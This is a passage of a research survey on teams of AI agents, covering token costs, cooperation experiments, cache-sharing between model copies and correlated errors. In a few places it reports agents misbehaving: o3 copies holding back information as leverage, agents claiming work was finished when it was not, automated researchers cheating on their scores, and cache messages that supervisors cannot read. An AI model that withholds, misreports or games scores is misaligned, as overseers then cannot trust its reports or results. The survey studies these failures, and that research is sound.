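Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested larger teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. Teams of one to 32 agents, all running a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot, built eight small web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent fell at first, was lowest at six agents for one application and about eight for the other seven, and then rose. The researchers call the region around eight agents "coordination-efficient".

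Tokens per agent is a poor measure of productivity, because every job uses some tokens regardless of the number of agents, and dividing these among more agents lowers the average whether or not the agents achieve anything. Suppose an application takes 64,000 tokens to write, each agent uses 5,000 tokens to read its instructions, and coordinating n agents takes another 1,000 × n² tokens.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
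|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 21,000 |
| 16 | 400,000 | 25,000 |
| 32 | 1,248,000 | 39,000 |

This invented team uses the fewest tokens per agent when it has eight agents, as most of the real teams did. But all five teams build the same application, and eight agents use 2.4 times as many tokens on it as one. Adding agents that do no useful work would lower the average even further. If one agent uses 70,000 tokens and 31 others each write a 100-token greeting, the average falls to about 2,300 tokens, which would make the team look 30 times as efficient as one agent alone.

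In the experiment, total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens to attempt the job. Beyond eight agents, tokens per agent rose too, which means total use was growing faster than the team. The extra tokens could have gone to coordination, or the larger teams could have written more code. The results don't include how long the teams took or how well the applications worked, so they don't show which explanation is right.

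Wu and colleagues did measure time and quality in a separate test, which compared their design with two existing systems. Their design has a coordinator that directs specialists, modeled on the "surgical team" Brooks recommended for programmers. On five applications, it completed 85.7% of the required features, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and the single-agent baseline. It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code and took 34% longer. Against MetaGPT, which gives agents job titles from a software company, it completed 84% of the features to MetaGPT's 51%, but used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. The better result against MetaGPT could therefore come from the organization or simply from the extra tokens.

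### Where the results agree and where they stop

The teams' results depended far more on how the work was divided than on how many agents did it. Mieczkowski and colleagues found this for speed, and their evidence is strong because they changed only the dependencies and kept the functions and models the same. Kim and colleagues found it for accuracy, but they compared whole benchmarks, which differ in many other ways. Wu's group didn't vary the dependencies.

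In all three studies, teams generally used more tokens than a single agent on the same job, even when they were no faster or more accurate. The measured increases ranged from small for assigned work on parallel jobs to almost sixfold on serial jobs.

Results are more mixed on whether a team needs a leader. Assigning the work made a large difference to the programming teams, but in the Google and MIT study, debating teams did as well on average as teams with an orchestrator. The type of work may explain the difference, since agents that debate an answer only exchange messages, while agents that write code change the same files and can destroy each other's work.

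The experiments provide little evidence about hundreds of agents. The speed measurements stop at five agents, the accuracy measurements at nine, and the token counts at 32. Extending the curves to larger numbers would be a mistake, because very different curves look alike at small sizes. In the earlier 100-hour example of Gunther's formula, pairwise coordination cuts the speedup of 100 workers by more than half, but it cuts the speedup of five workers only from 4.17 to 4.10, a difference too small for an experiment with five repeats to detect.

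The experiments also don't show how much extra computing power helps on a hard problem. If one agent can write 20 simple functions correctly, more agents can finish sooner but can't write them better. A more useful experiment would give a difficult task to one agent, to a team with several times as many tokens, and to one agent with as many tokens as the whole team, then compare time and quality.

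Long projects could suit teams better or worse than these short jobs. Over a month, the effort of learning the project becomes a smaller share of each agent's work, but the agents' separate changes also accumulate and conflict. Every job in these experiments was small enough for one agent to attempt alone. On a project many times larger than its context, a lone agent would have to work from notes and summaries, as agents in a team do, and would lose part of the advantage it had here.

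## Experiments on whether agents with a common goal cooperate and share what they know

In the programming teams that organized themselves, agents claimed the same functions and overwrote each other's files, although they all ran the same model and wanted the same job done. Those failures could be blamed on the setup, but many agents also cooperated badly when three research groups tested whether agents with a shared goal help each other when helping is easy. Copies might be expected to help in such cases because they have no pay to bargain over and nothing to gain by holding back.

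### Helping when it costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built an office game for ten agents, all running the same model. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own share. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. Over 20 rounds, the agents ask each other for the pieces they lack, send pieces that others have asked for and submit finished tasks. A public directory lists who holds what. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and to maximize the revenue of the whole system.

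An agent that asks for everything it needs in one round can submit its tasks in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each should therefore complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A simple program that follows this policy completed 204. No language model came close without help.

To find out whether work was lost in asking or in answering, the researchers automated one side at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests and the agents had to answer them. In the other, the agents had to send the requests and software answered every one truthfully. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

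| Model | Agents ask and answer | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer depended on other copies of itself for answers. Its private notes also suggest that the copies were not cooperating fully. About 39% of the notes contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to use a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the agents had nothing to bargain for in the game.

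Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the models that withhold information, but the evidence is weaker. In the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests, and it almost never mentioned holding anything back in its notes. It also did much worse when software asked on its behalf than when it asked for itself, which withholding alone doesn't explain. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

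The researchers then doubled the team to 20 agents, which also doubled the number of tasks on offer. Teams of o3-mini completed 187 tasks instead of 103, but their reported "pipeline efficiency" fell from 95% to 47%, and o3's fell from 45% to 18%. Pipeline efficiency is defined as the share of tasks an agent submits out of those for which it holds all four pieces. The 10-agent figures follow this definition, but for every model the 20-agent figure equals completed tasks divided by 400, the most that 20 agents could be expected to complete. The reported drop therefore doesn't show that o3-mini agents in the larger team failed to submit half of the tasks they could have. Dividing by the maximum for both team sizes gives a smaller drop.

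| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Share of 200 | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 66% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 51% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 42% | 20% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17% | 18% |

Output per agent fell by 9% for o3-mini, which is within the variation between runs, and didn't fall for o3. Claude Sonnet 4 had the clearest drop, 23%, and its agents sent 5.9 messages per task, up from 3.5. Twenty DeepSeek-R1 agents got no more done than ten did, though DeepSeek-R1's results varied a lot between runs.

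Small changes to the rules substantially increased some models' output. GPT-5-mini's output doubled when the instructions spelled out the best policy (ask for everything you need, send what others request, submit at once). Paying the sender $1,000 per piece of information, a tenth of what a task earns, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's total. Shulman's superorganism depends on copies that will sacrifice themselves for each other, but the o3 copies did better when they were paid to share information.

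### Two agents with one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation on software with 652 tasks, each of which adds two features to a real open-source program. Either one agent writes both features, or two agents running the same model write one each. The two agents work on separate copies of the program and can communicate only by sending each other messages. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged, so the agents have to coordinate their changes.

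| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take twice as many as a lone agent, but pairs still did worse. The score doesn't account for time, and two agents working at once might have finished sooner.

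For the version of the paper at the COLM conference in October 2026, Khatua's group tested whether splitting such closely connected work is also hard for people. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten, while agents solved three in ten. The group also found that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could write its own feature alone.

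GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could send each other messages. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits, but code can merge without conflicts and still not work. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest.

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups. In 42% of cases, an agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it hadn't. For example, one agent said where it would insert a list of filters, and the other wrote its code as though the list would never exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, sometimes after reporting the work as finished. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example when nobody answered a question about which approach to take. The percentages cover only failed runs, so they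 don't show how often agents in successful pairs also ignored each other.

Success also fell as teams grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four, on 46 tasks. Some of that fall would happen even without coordination problems if each agent had its own feature to write, as in the main experiment. If features succeed independently and two both work 69% of the time, three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The rest of the decline comes from coordination problems, but its size is a rough estimate because there were so few tasks.

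### Teams that average away what one member knows

In those two experiments, no agent knew more about the whole job than the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave one agent the answers to see whether the rest would use them. Their teams did two classic exercises from research on human groups, ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. Most teams had four agents, either all copies of one small model (Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini) or two of each. The informed agent received the official experts' reasoning about every item. The team talked for four rounds and then voted.

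In the fire-at-sea exercise, the teams' rankings had 56% more error than the informed agent's ranking alone, and in the moon exercise they had 79% more. Telling everyone which agent was the expert didn't help, as errors were still 59% and 82% above the expert's. When all four agents were copies, the expert differed from the others only in its context, so this is close to a pure test of whether copies use what one of them knows.

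The transcripts suggest that teams fail to use their expert's knowledge because they compromise instead of deferring to the expert. In one moon discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit should rank low because the crew would be on the sunlit side in suits that control their temperature. Another agent agreed that these were valid points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors (a correlation of 0.55 in the moon exercise). Errors also grew as teams went from two agents to four to eight. The voting rule contributes to this growth, because one informed agent in a team of eight has to persuade several others before its knowledge affects the result. Averaging also gave teams some protection, since an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

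Teams did better at combining facts than at deferring to an expert. In a third exercise, each agent held hidden facts about one candidate in a student election, and the team could identify the best candidate only by combining those facts. Error was 66% above the benchmark when the agents didn't know who held which facts. When they did know, it was 17% above, which is close enough to the benchmark that the difference could be noise. A directory of who knows what takes little effort to write, and here it removed most of the excess error.

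In the paper, teams of different models that did not know which member was the expert did 6.3% to 41.1% worse on exam questions than an ideal that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. The figure is best known as how much worse teams do than their best member even when they know who the expert is, but the paper's results don't support that wording. Teams that did know beat the best single model on four of the five tests, for example by 36% to 29% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In practice, though, nobody can tell a team which member is strongest on each question.

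### Kinds of failure

The most widely used classification of such failures is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group is flaws in the system's design, such as giving an agent the wrong task. The second, "inter-agent misalignment", is breakdowns between agents. The third is failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

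*LumiMAS* (2025) lists some of the breakdowns between agents. An agent may restart a conversation and lose its context, drift from the task, withhold important data, ignore a colleague's input, or do something other than what its reasoning called for. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a rate of 32.3% for these breakdowns as a whole, but only 0.8% for withheld information and 1.9% for ignored input. In CooperBench, by contrast, an agent disregarded what its partner had told it in 42% of failed pairs. The two classifications define their categories differently, and agents that follow a framework's fixed workflow have fewer chances to ignore each other than two programmers editing the same function.

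Researchers who build such classifications usually start from runs that failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deliberately selects failed runs to trace how errors spread through a discussion. The resulting classification is a useful checklist for repairing a system, but it can't show how much output would rise if one kind of failure were eliminated, because a run that avoids that failure may still fail in another way.

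### What a message leaves out

When one copy briefs another, it has to compress its context into a message, because copies with the same weights still have separate contexts. Suppose a copy has read 50,000 tokens of billing code and writes a 500-token summary. It has to pick the 1% that its partner will need without seeing the partner's context, and the partner can't ask about a detail it doesn't know exists.

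One CooperBench pair miscommunicated despite exchanging ten messages with more than 3,000 words in total. The agents were extending a function in Jinja2, a program for filling in web templates, that sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code, and nearly all of the conversation was about which lines each agent would edit. The case option should have been off by default, to match another function in the program. The agent responsible for it said so, but its partner later described it as on by default, and neither noticed the difference. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing where to make changes and poor at agreeing what the changes should do.

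A copy can avoid choosing what to share by forwarding its entire context, but the members of a large team can't read every other member's context. Sending text also loses whatever the sender worked out internally while reading. According to *KVMARK* (2026), the receiving agent breaks the message into tokens again and processes it from the beginning, without any of the sender's internal state.

### Passing internal state instead of text

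Unlike human colleagues, copies of one model can pass on their internal state directly, because the numbers inside one copy mean the same thing inside another.

In each of its layers, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To choose the next token, the model compares a query computed from the current token with the keys of all the earlier tokens and draws mostly on the values of those that match best. Software stores the keys and values in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

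*Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on the fact that the model's next token depends on the cache, not on the words that produced it. To pass agent A's state to agent B, software joins A's cache at every layer to the cache of B's own instructions and renumbers the positions so that the two form one continuous sequence. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), B then resumes writing as if it had read everything A had read.

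The method depends on agents having the same or nearly the same weights. *Agent Primitives* tests only agents that run the same model, and *KVComm* (2025) tests only two instances of one model or two versions fine-tuned from it. Some other methods pass different parts of the internal state. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes two of them. One inserts the sender's activations for its last token into the receiver. In the other, LatentMAS, agents reason without writing words and add the result to a shared cache.

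Two copies that read the same text from the beginning compute the same cache, apart from rounding. Receiving A's cache therefore saves B the time needed to read A's full text. It gives B more information than a short message would, but no more than the full text, unless A has reasoned in a form it never wrote down.

Even so, the reported gains are real improvements over agents that send ordinary messages. According to *KVMARK*, earlier experiments consistently showed higher accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and programming tests, with no extra training. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) tested a small trained adapter that sends the receiver a compressed summary of what it doesn't already know. In early experiments with agents that had different contexts, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one was 23% higher than with text, and communication was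 8.5 times as fast. The adapter translates between models, which copies don't need, so the speed gain is probably a better guide than the accuracy gain to how much copies could benefit.

Sending a whole cache takes a lot of bandwidth. Suppose a model has 60 layers and stores 4,000 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. Each token then takes up 480 kilobytes, and a 50,000-token context takes up 24 gigabytes, compared with about 200 kilobytes for the text itself. To send less, *KVMARK* describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions, and the key-layer method sends the cache of a single layer. With both methods, as with written messages, something has to decide what the receiver will need.

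A cache from a colleague also fills as much of the receiver's context as the text would have, so sharing caches doesn't let one copy take in more colleagues' work. People supervising the agents can read their messages but not their caches, and *KVMARK* warns that the compression methods don't detect whether someone has altered a cache in transit. Patel's firm with "approximately no miscommunication" would need to solve each of these problems.

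A richer communication channel also wouldn't fix many of the failures. In the largest group of failed CooperBench runs, the agent received the information but didn't act on it. Pappu's teams discussed the expert's reasons but then averaged the expert's view with everyone else's.

### Training, instructions or divided information

The office game gives the best evidence that training matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of the possible tasks and o3 completed 17% under the same rules, instructions and division of information, so the difference must come from the models. It is much less clear which part of their training caused it. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they didn't compare models from before and after that training. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when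 a user may be lying but unhelpful when the claim comes from a partner whose files they can't see. They didn't test this explanation either.

Better instructions fix some of the problem. Spelling out the policy raised o3's output by 83%, but only to 31% of what the simple program achieved. CooperBench repeatedly rewrote its instructions to prevent the failures already seen, but this brought only marginal improvements. Instructions seem to work best when the right procedure is short and known in advance, which is true of the office game but rarely of software.

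Dividing information between agents creates the difficulty. One GPT-5 agent with both features in its context solved 48% of the CooperBench tasks, while two agents with one feature each solved 28%. But human pairs coped with the same division, so it doesn't explain the failures alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of cooperative games that found a similar pattern. Language models did well when the players clearly shared the same knowledge and struggled when they had to work out what their partner believed. Copies have a good model of a partner with the same weights, but in these experiments they often failed to remember that its context was different.

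Stronger models weren't reliably better at cooperating in these experiments, though most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. In the office game, the correlation between general ability and tasks completed was 0.16, but with only eight models, a moderate relationship in either direction can't be ruled out. In CooperBench, GPT-5 kept more of its solo performance than MiniMax-M2 did and about as much as the much weaker Qwen3-Coder. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't be enough, because a badly designed organization can fail even when its members are capable.

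Newer agents can build a substantial program together when they get test results on their combined work. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) tried ten ways of coordinating agents that were building an instant-messaging application from scratch. After each of up to three rounds, software deployed the whole application, tested it and returned the scores. The best run with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 out of 100 in 110 minutes and cost about $654, and the best with GPT-5.5 scored 96 in 74 minutes and cost $138. CooperBench's agents couldn't test the merged program, so much of this success may come from the feedback, which would help a lone agent too. The scores don't separate the effect of feedback from any improvement in how the newer models cooperate.

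## Experiments on duplicated effort and shared mistakes among copies

In the experiments on cooperation, each agent had its own share of a job. A company can also give every copy the whole problem and keep the best or most common result. This takes almost no coordination, because the copies have no work to divide and little to merge. Instead, duplicated effort and correlated errors limit the gains from adding copies, because the hundredth copy may try the same thing as the first and fail for the same reason.

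### Searching for one success

In the earlier example of repeated attempts, each one succeeded 30% of the time. In general, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1, ten attempts give 65%, 22 give 90% and 44 give 99%.

Copies of a model usually fall short of this because q varies between problems. The table shows three imaginary sets of problems, and a model's average success rate on each set is 10%.

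| Set of problems | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every problem | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 20% chance on half, no chance on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Always solves one in ten, never the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A researcher who runs the model once on each problem can't tell these sets apart.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. A stronger system, the best of the time, fixed 43% with a single attempt. If every bug had been equally hard for the model, five independent attempts per bug would have fixed 58%. The model needed 250 because it fixed some bugs easily and many others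 rarely or never. Across several tasks, Brown and colleagues often found that each tenfold increase in attempts solved roughly the same additional share of problems.

### Recognizing the right answer

The 56% includes every bug for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer facing a new bug may not have such tests. Where no automatic check existed, Brown and colleagues tried voting and reward models (models trained to score answers), but the results from both stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

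Picking out a correct answer also gets harder as correct answers become rarer. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones would accept about one correct answer and five wrong ones from a hundred attempts. Only about one in six accepted answers would be right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% overstates what the models know, because 15 random guesses would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time if each question has four options.

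A different model may be a better checker than another copy. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers to each problem from one model, Qwen3-235B, and compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement with other models worked best on every test that left room for improvement. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it beat taking the model's own most common answer by 20 percentage points. Having a single model score the answers worked worst.

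### Averaging opinions

If one copy in 50 solves a problem, a hundred independent copies have an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer, but a majority vote won't find it. Averaging opinions is a different task, and it works when most of them are roughly right and their errors point in different directions, as they might with forecasts or cost estimates.

Let n copies each estimate a quantity, with errors of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two copies' errors. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

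σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the n copies are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 copies are worth about 3.3 independent opinions. Adding more copies barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | Any number of copies |
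|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for the share of correct answers in repeated attempts by one model. Differences in difficulty between problems are enough to produce the correlation, even if the copies choose their words independently. In the three sets of problems above, the correlation between two attempts is 0, 0.11 and 1.

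The formula gives the precision of an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. It also assumes that all the opinions are equally good. If they aren't, a panel equivalent to two independent opinions may still do worse than its best member.

### How closely errors match

The most direct measurement of shared mistakes among copies comes from Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, the errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Across all four sets, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 for the same model and from 0.37 to 0.60 for different models.

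Most other measurements concern judges, models that grade or label text, and most compare different models rather than copies of one model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families do tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Some of the questions are ambiguous, but Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the shortfall.

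*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that pick the better of two responses. Its ten main judges were five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels on products in online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

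| Source | Opinions | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, one model | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, different models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
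| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people's forecasts are worth 3.6 independent ones. At 0.77, forecasts from any number of models are worth at most 1.3 independent ones.

The judges in the table's least correlated panel were also weak, right only about 63% of the time. Better models tend to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher among more accurate models, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. Hossain's group found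 that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40), so a second opinion from a competitor's model may add little.

### Different prompts, models and training

A company can vary its AI workforce by telling one copy to think like a mathematician and another like a lawyer, mixing in other models, or training some copies further. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two methods on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Teams of two to 16 agents ran small open models (Qwen, Llama or Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion weights) and either voted or debated. The table gives the best average accuracy that voting teams reached at any size.

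| Team | Same prompt | A different persona for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Three models mixed | 71.5% | 76.9% |

Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, while diverse teams kept improving up to about eight. Two agents with different models and personas outscored 16 identical agents, with a score of 67.7%.

The table's first row is the important comparison for a workforce of copies, and there different personas added half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues also used the similarity of a team's written answers to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning it produced. On a set of science questions, personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Mixing models raised the number only to 1.25 but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The personas seem to have changed the copies' writing more than their mistakes.

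The gain from mixing models may be smaller in practice. The one-model figures average three teams, each using a different model, but a company would run its best model. Yang and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to larger models or to agents that use tools on long tasks.

Other evidence on prompts is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new prompt left judges more correlated than a new family did. Hossain's group asked each open model either to compare two responses directly or to rate each one first. A model's errors under the two methods were slightly less correlated than those of two different models on one set of responses, but much more correlated on another.

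Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied but can also make it less accurate. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that in some small panels, replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

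Further training has so far done little to make copies differ, though few experiments have aimed at that. Hossain's group gave two copies of a Qwen model the same training but with different random choices. The two still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) comes closer to testing training for variety. After a small model was trained to propose original research, its proposals were spread more evenly over seven kinds of research, by the equivalent of about 1.4 extra kinds. This shows more variety within one model's output, but not that the additional ideas work.

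Software can also make a model's answers differ more from one another as it writes them. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by about five percentage points on school mathematics and three on harder problems. The gain on school mathematics came from problems the model had never solved before, though it might have solved some of them with more ordinary attempts. The added variety can make voting less accurate, because a wrong answer may win on a problem where every answer used to be correct. A company that needs only one correct answer should therefore accept more variety than one that needs reliable results on average.

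### Parallel copies doing research

Copies have more ways to differ in research than on a multiple-choice question, but their ideas still overlap a lot. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 leading models to read papers and propose hypotheses that would extend them. Ten hypotheses about a materials-science paper from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. These counts may understate the variety because they depend on how similar the texts are, and hypotheses about the same paper share much of its vocabulary. Growth models treat such overlap across a whole field as one reason for a parallelization penalty.

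In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a real research problem at Anthropic, which was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods. The copies, which shared findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

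Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of starting the nine copies. In one, each copy received a different research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that these directions were deliberately vague, such as examining the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. In the other, the copies chose their own directions and soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. The copies with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Asking Claude to write a long list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because the list favored the same few approaches.

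The experiment compared one team with another, so luck may account for some of the difference. The scores may also be unreliable, because the copies could submit answers as often as they liked and some found ways to cheat. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of research into hours, but their figures indicate a limit. A thousand copies would use up 800 hours of work in 48 minutes, while a single training run could take up to two hours. Few copies could learn from their own experiments in 48 minutes, let alone from each other's.

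A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no benefit from assigned directions. Teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, such as deception. The copies again converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas fell slightly. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't, and giving five copies five different human ideas didn't help either.

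The studies may have had different results because they used different problems. Known methods had done badly on the first problem, so a copy that looked elsewhere had more to gain. Published methods already worked on the second, and refining them may have been the best use of five copies. On two of the faults, the copies switched methods when another did better, so they weren't simply stuck. But the studies also used different models and gave different kinds of direction, so this explanation is uncertain.

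Requiring the copies to be original had mixed results. When Chen's group allowed only methods that another model rated as novel, scores on the main tests matched or beat those of ordinary runs. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), agents doing financial research proposed trading signals over several rounds. Runs with more varied ideas within each round tended to get higher final scores (the rank correlation between similarity and score was −0.43). But the 28 runs came from only four models, and the two that produced the most varied ideas may also have been better at the research.

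Copies can also get stuck because of what is in their contexts. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight identical agents on the same optimization problem. The agents' best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. Each agent settled on one approach and kept refining it. So independent copies differ mostly in the approach they happen to settle on early.

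Cai's group then tested three ways of using the same budget on 13 long tasks. The first was a single long run. The second was four separate runs, each a quarter as long, of which only the best counted. The third, fork-and-flush, ran four copies briefly, then let the one with the highest score continue alone. Twice more during the run, four new copies started from the current leader's files but with empty contexts, and the best of them took over. On a scale where 0 is roughly the worst result on each task and 1 the best, the single long run averaged 0.47, the four separate runs 0.54 and fork-and-flush 0.78.

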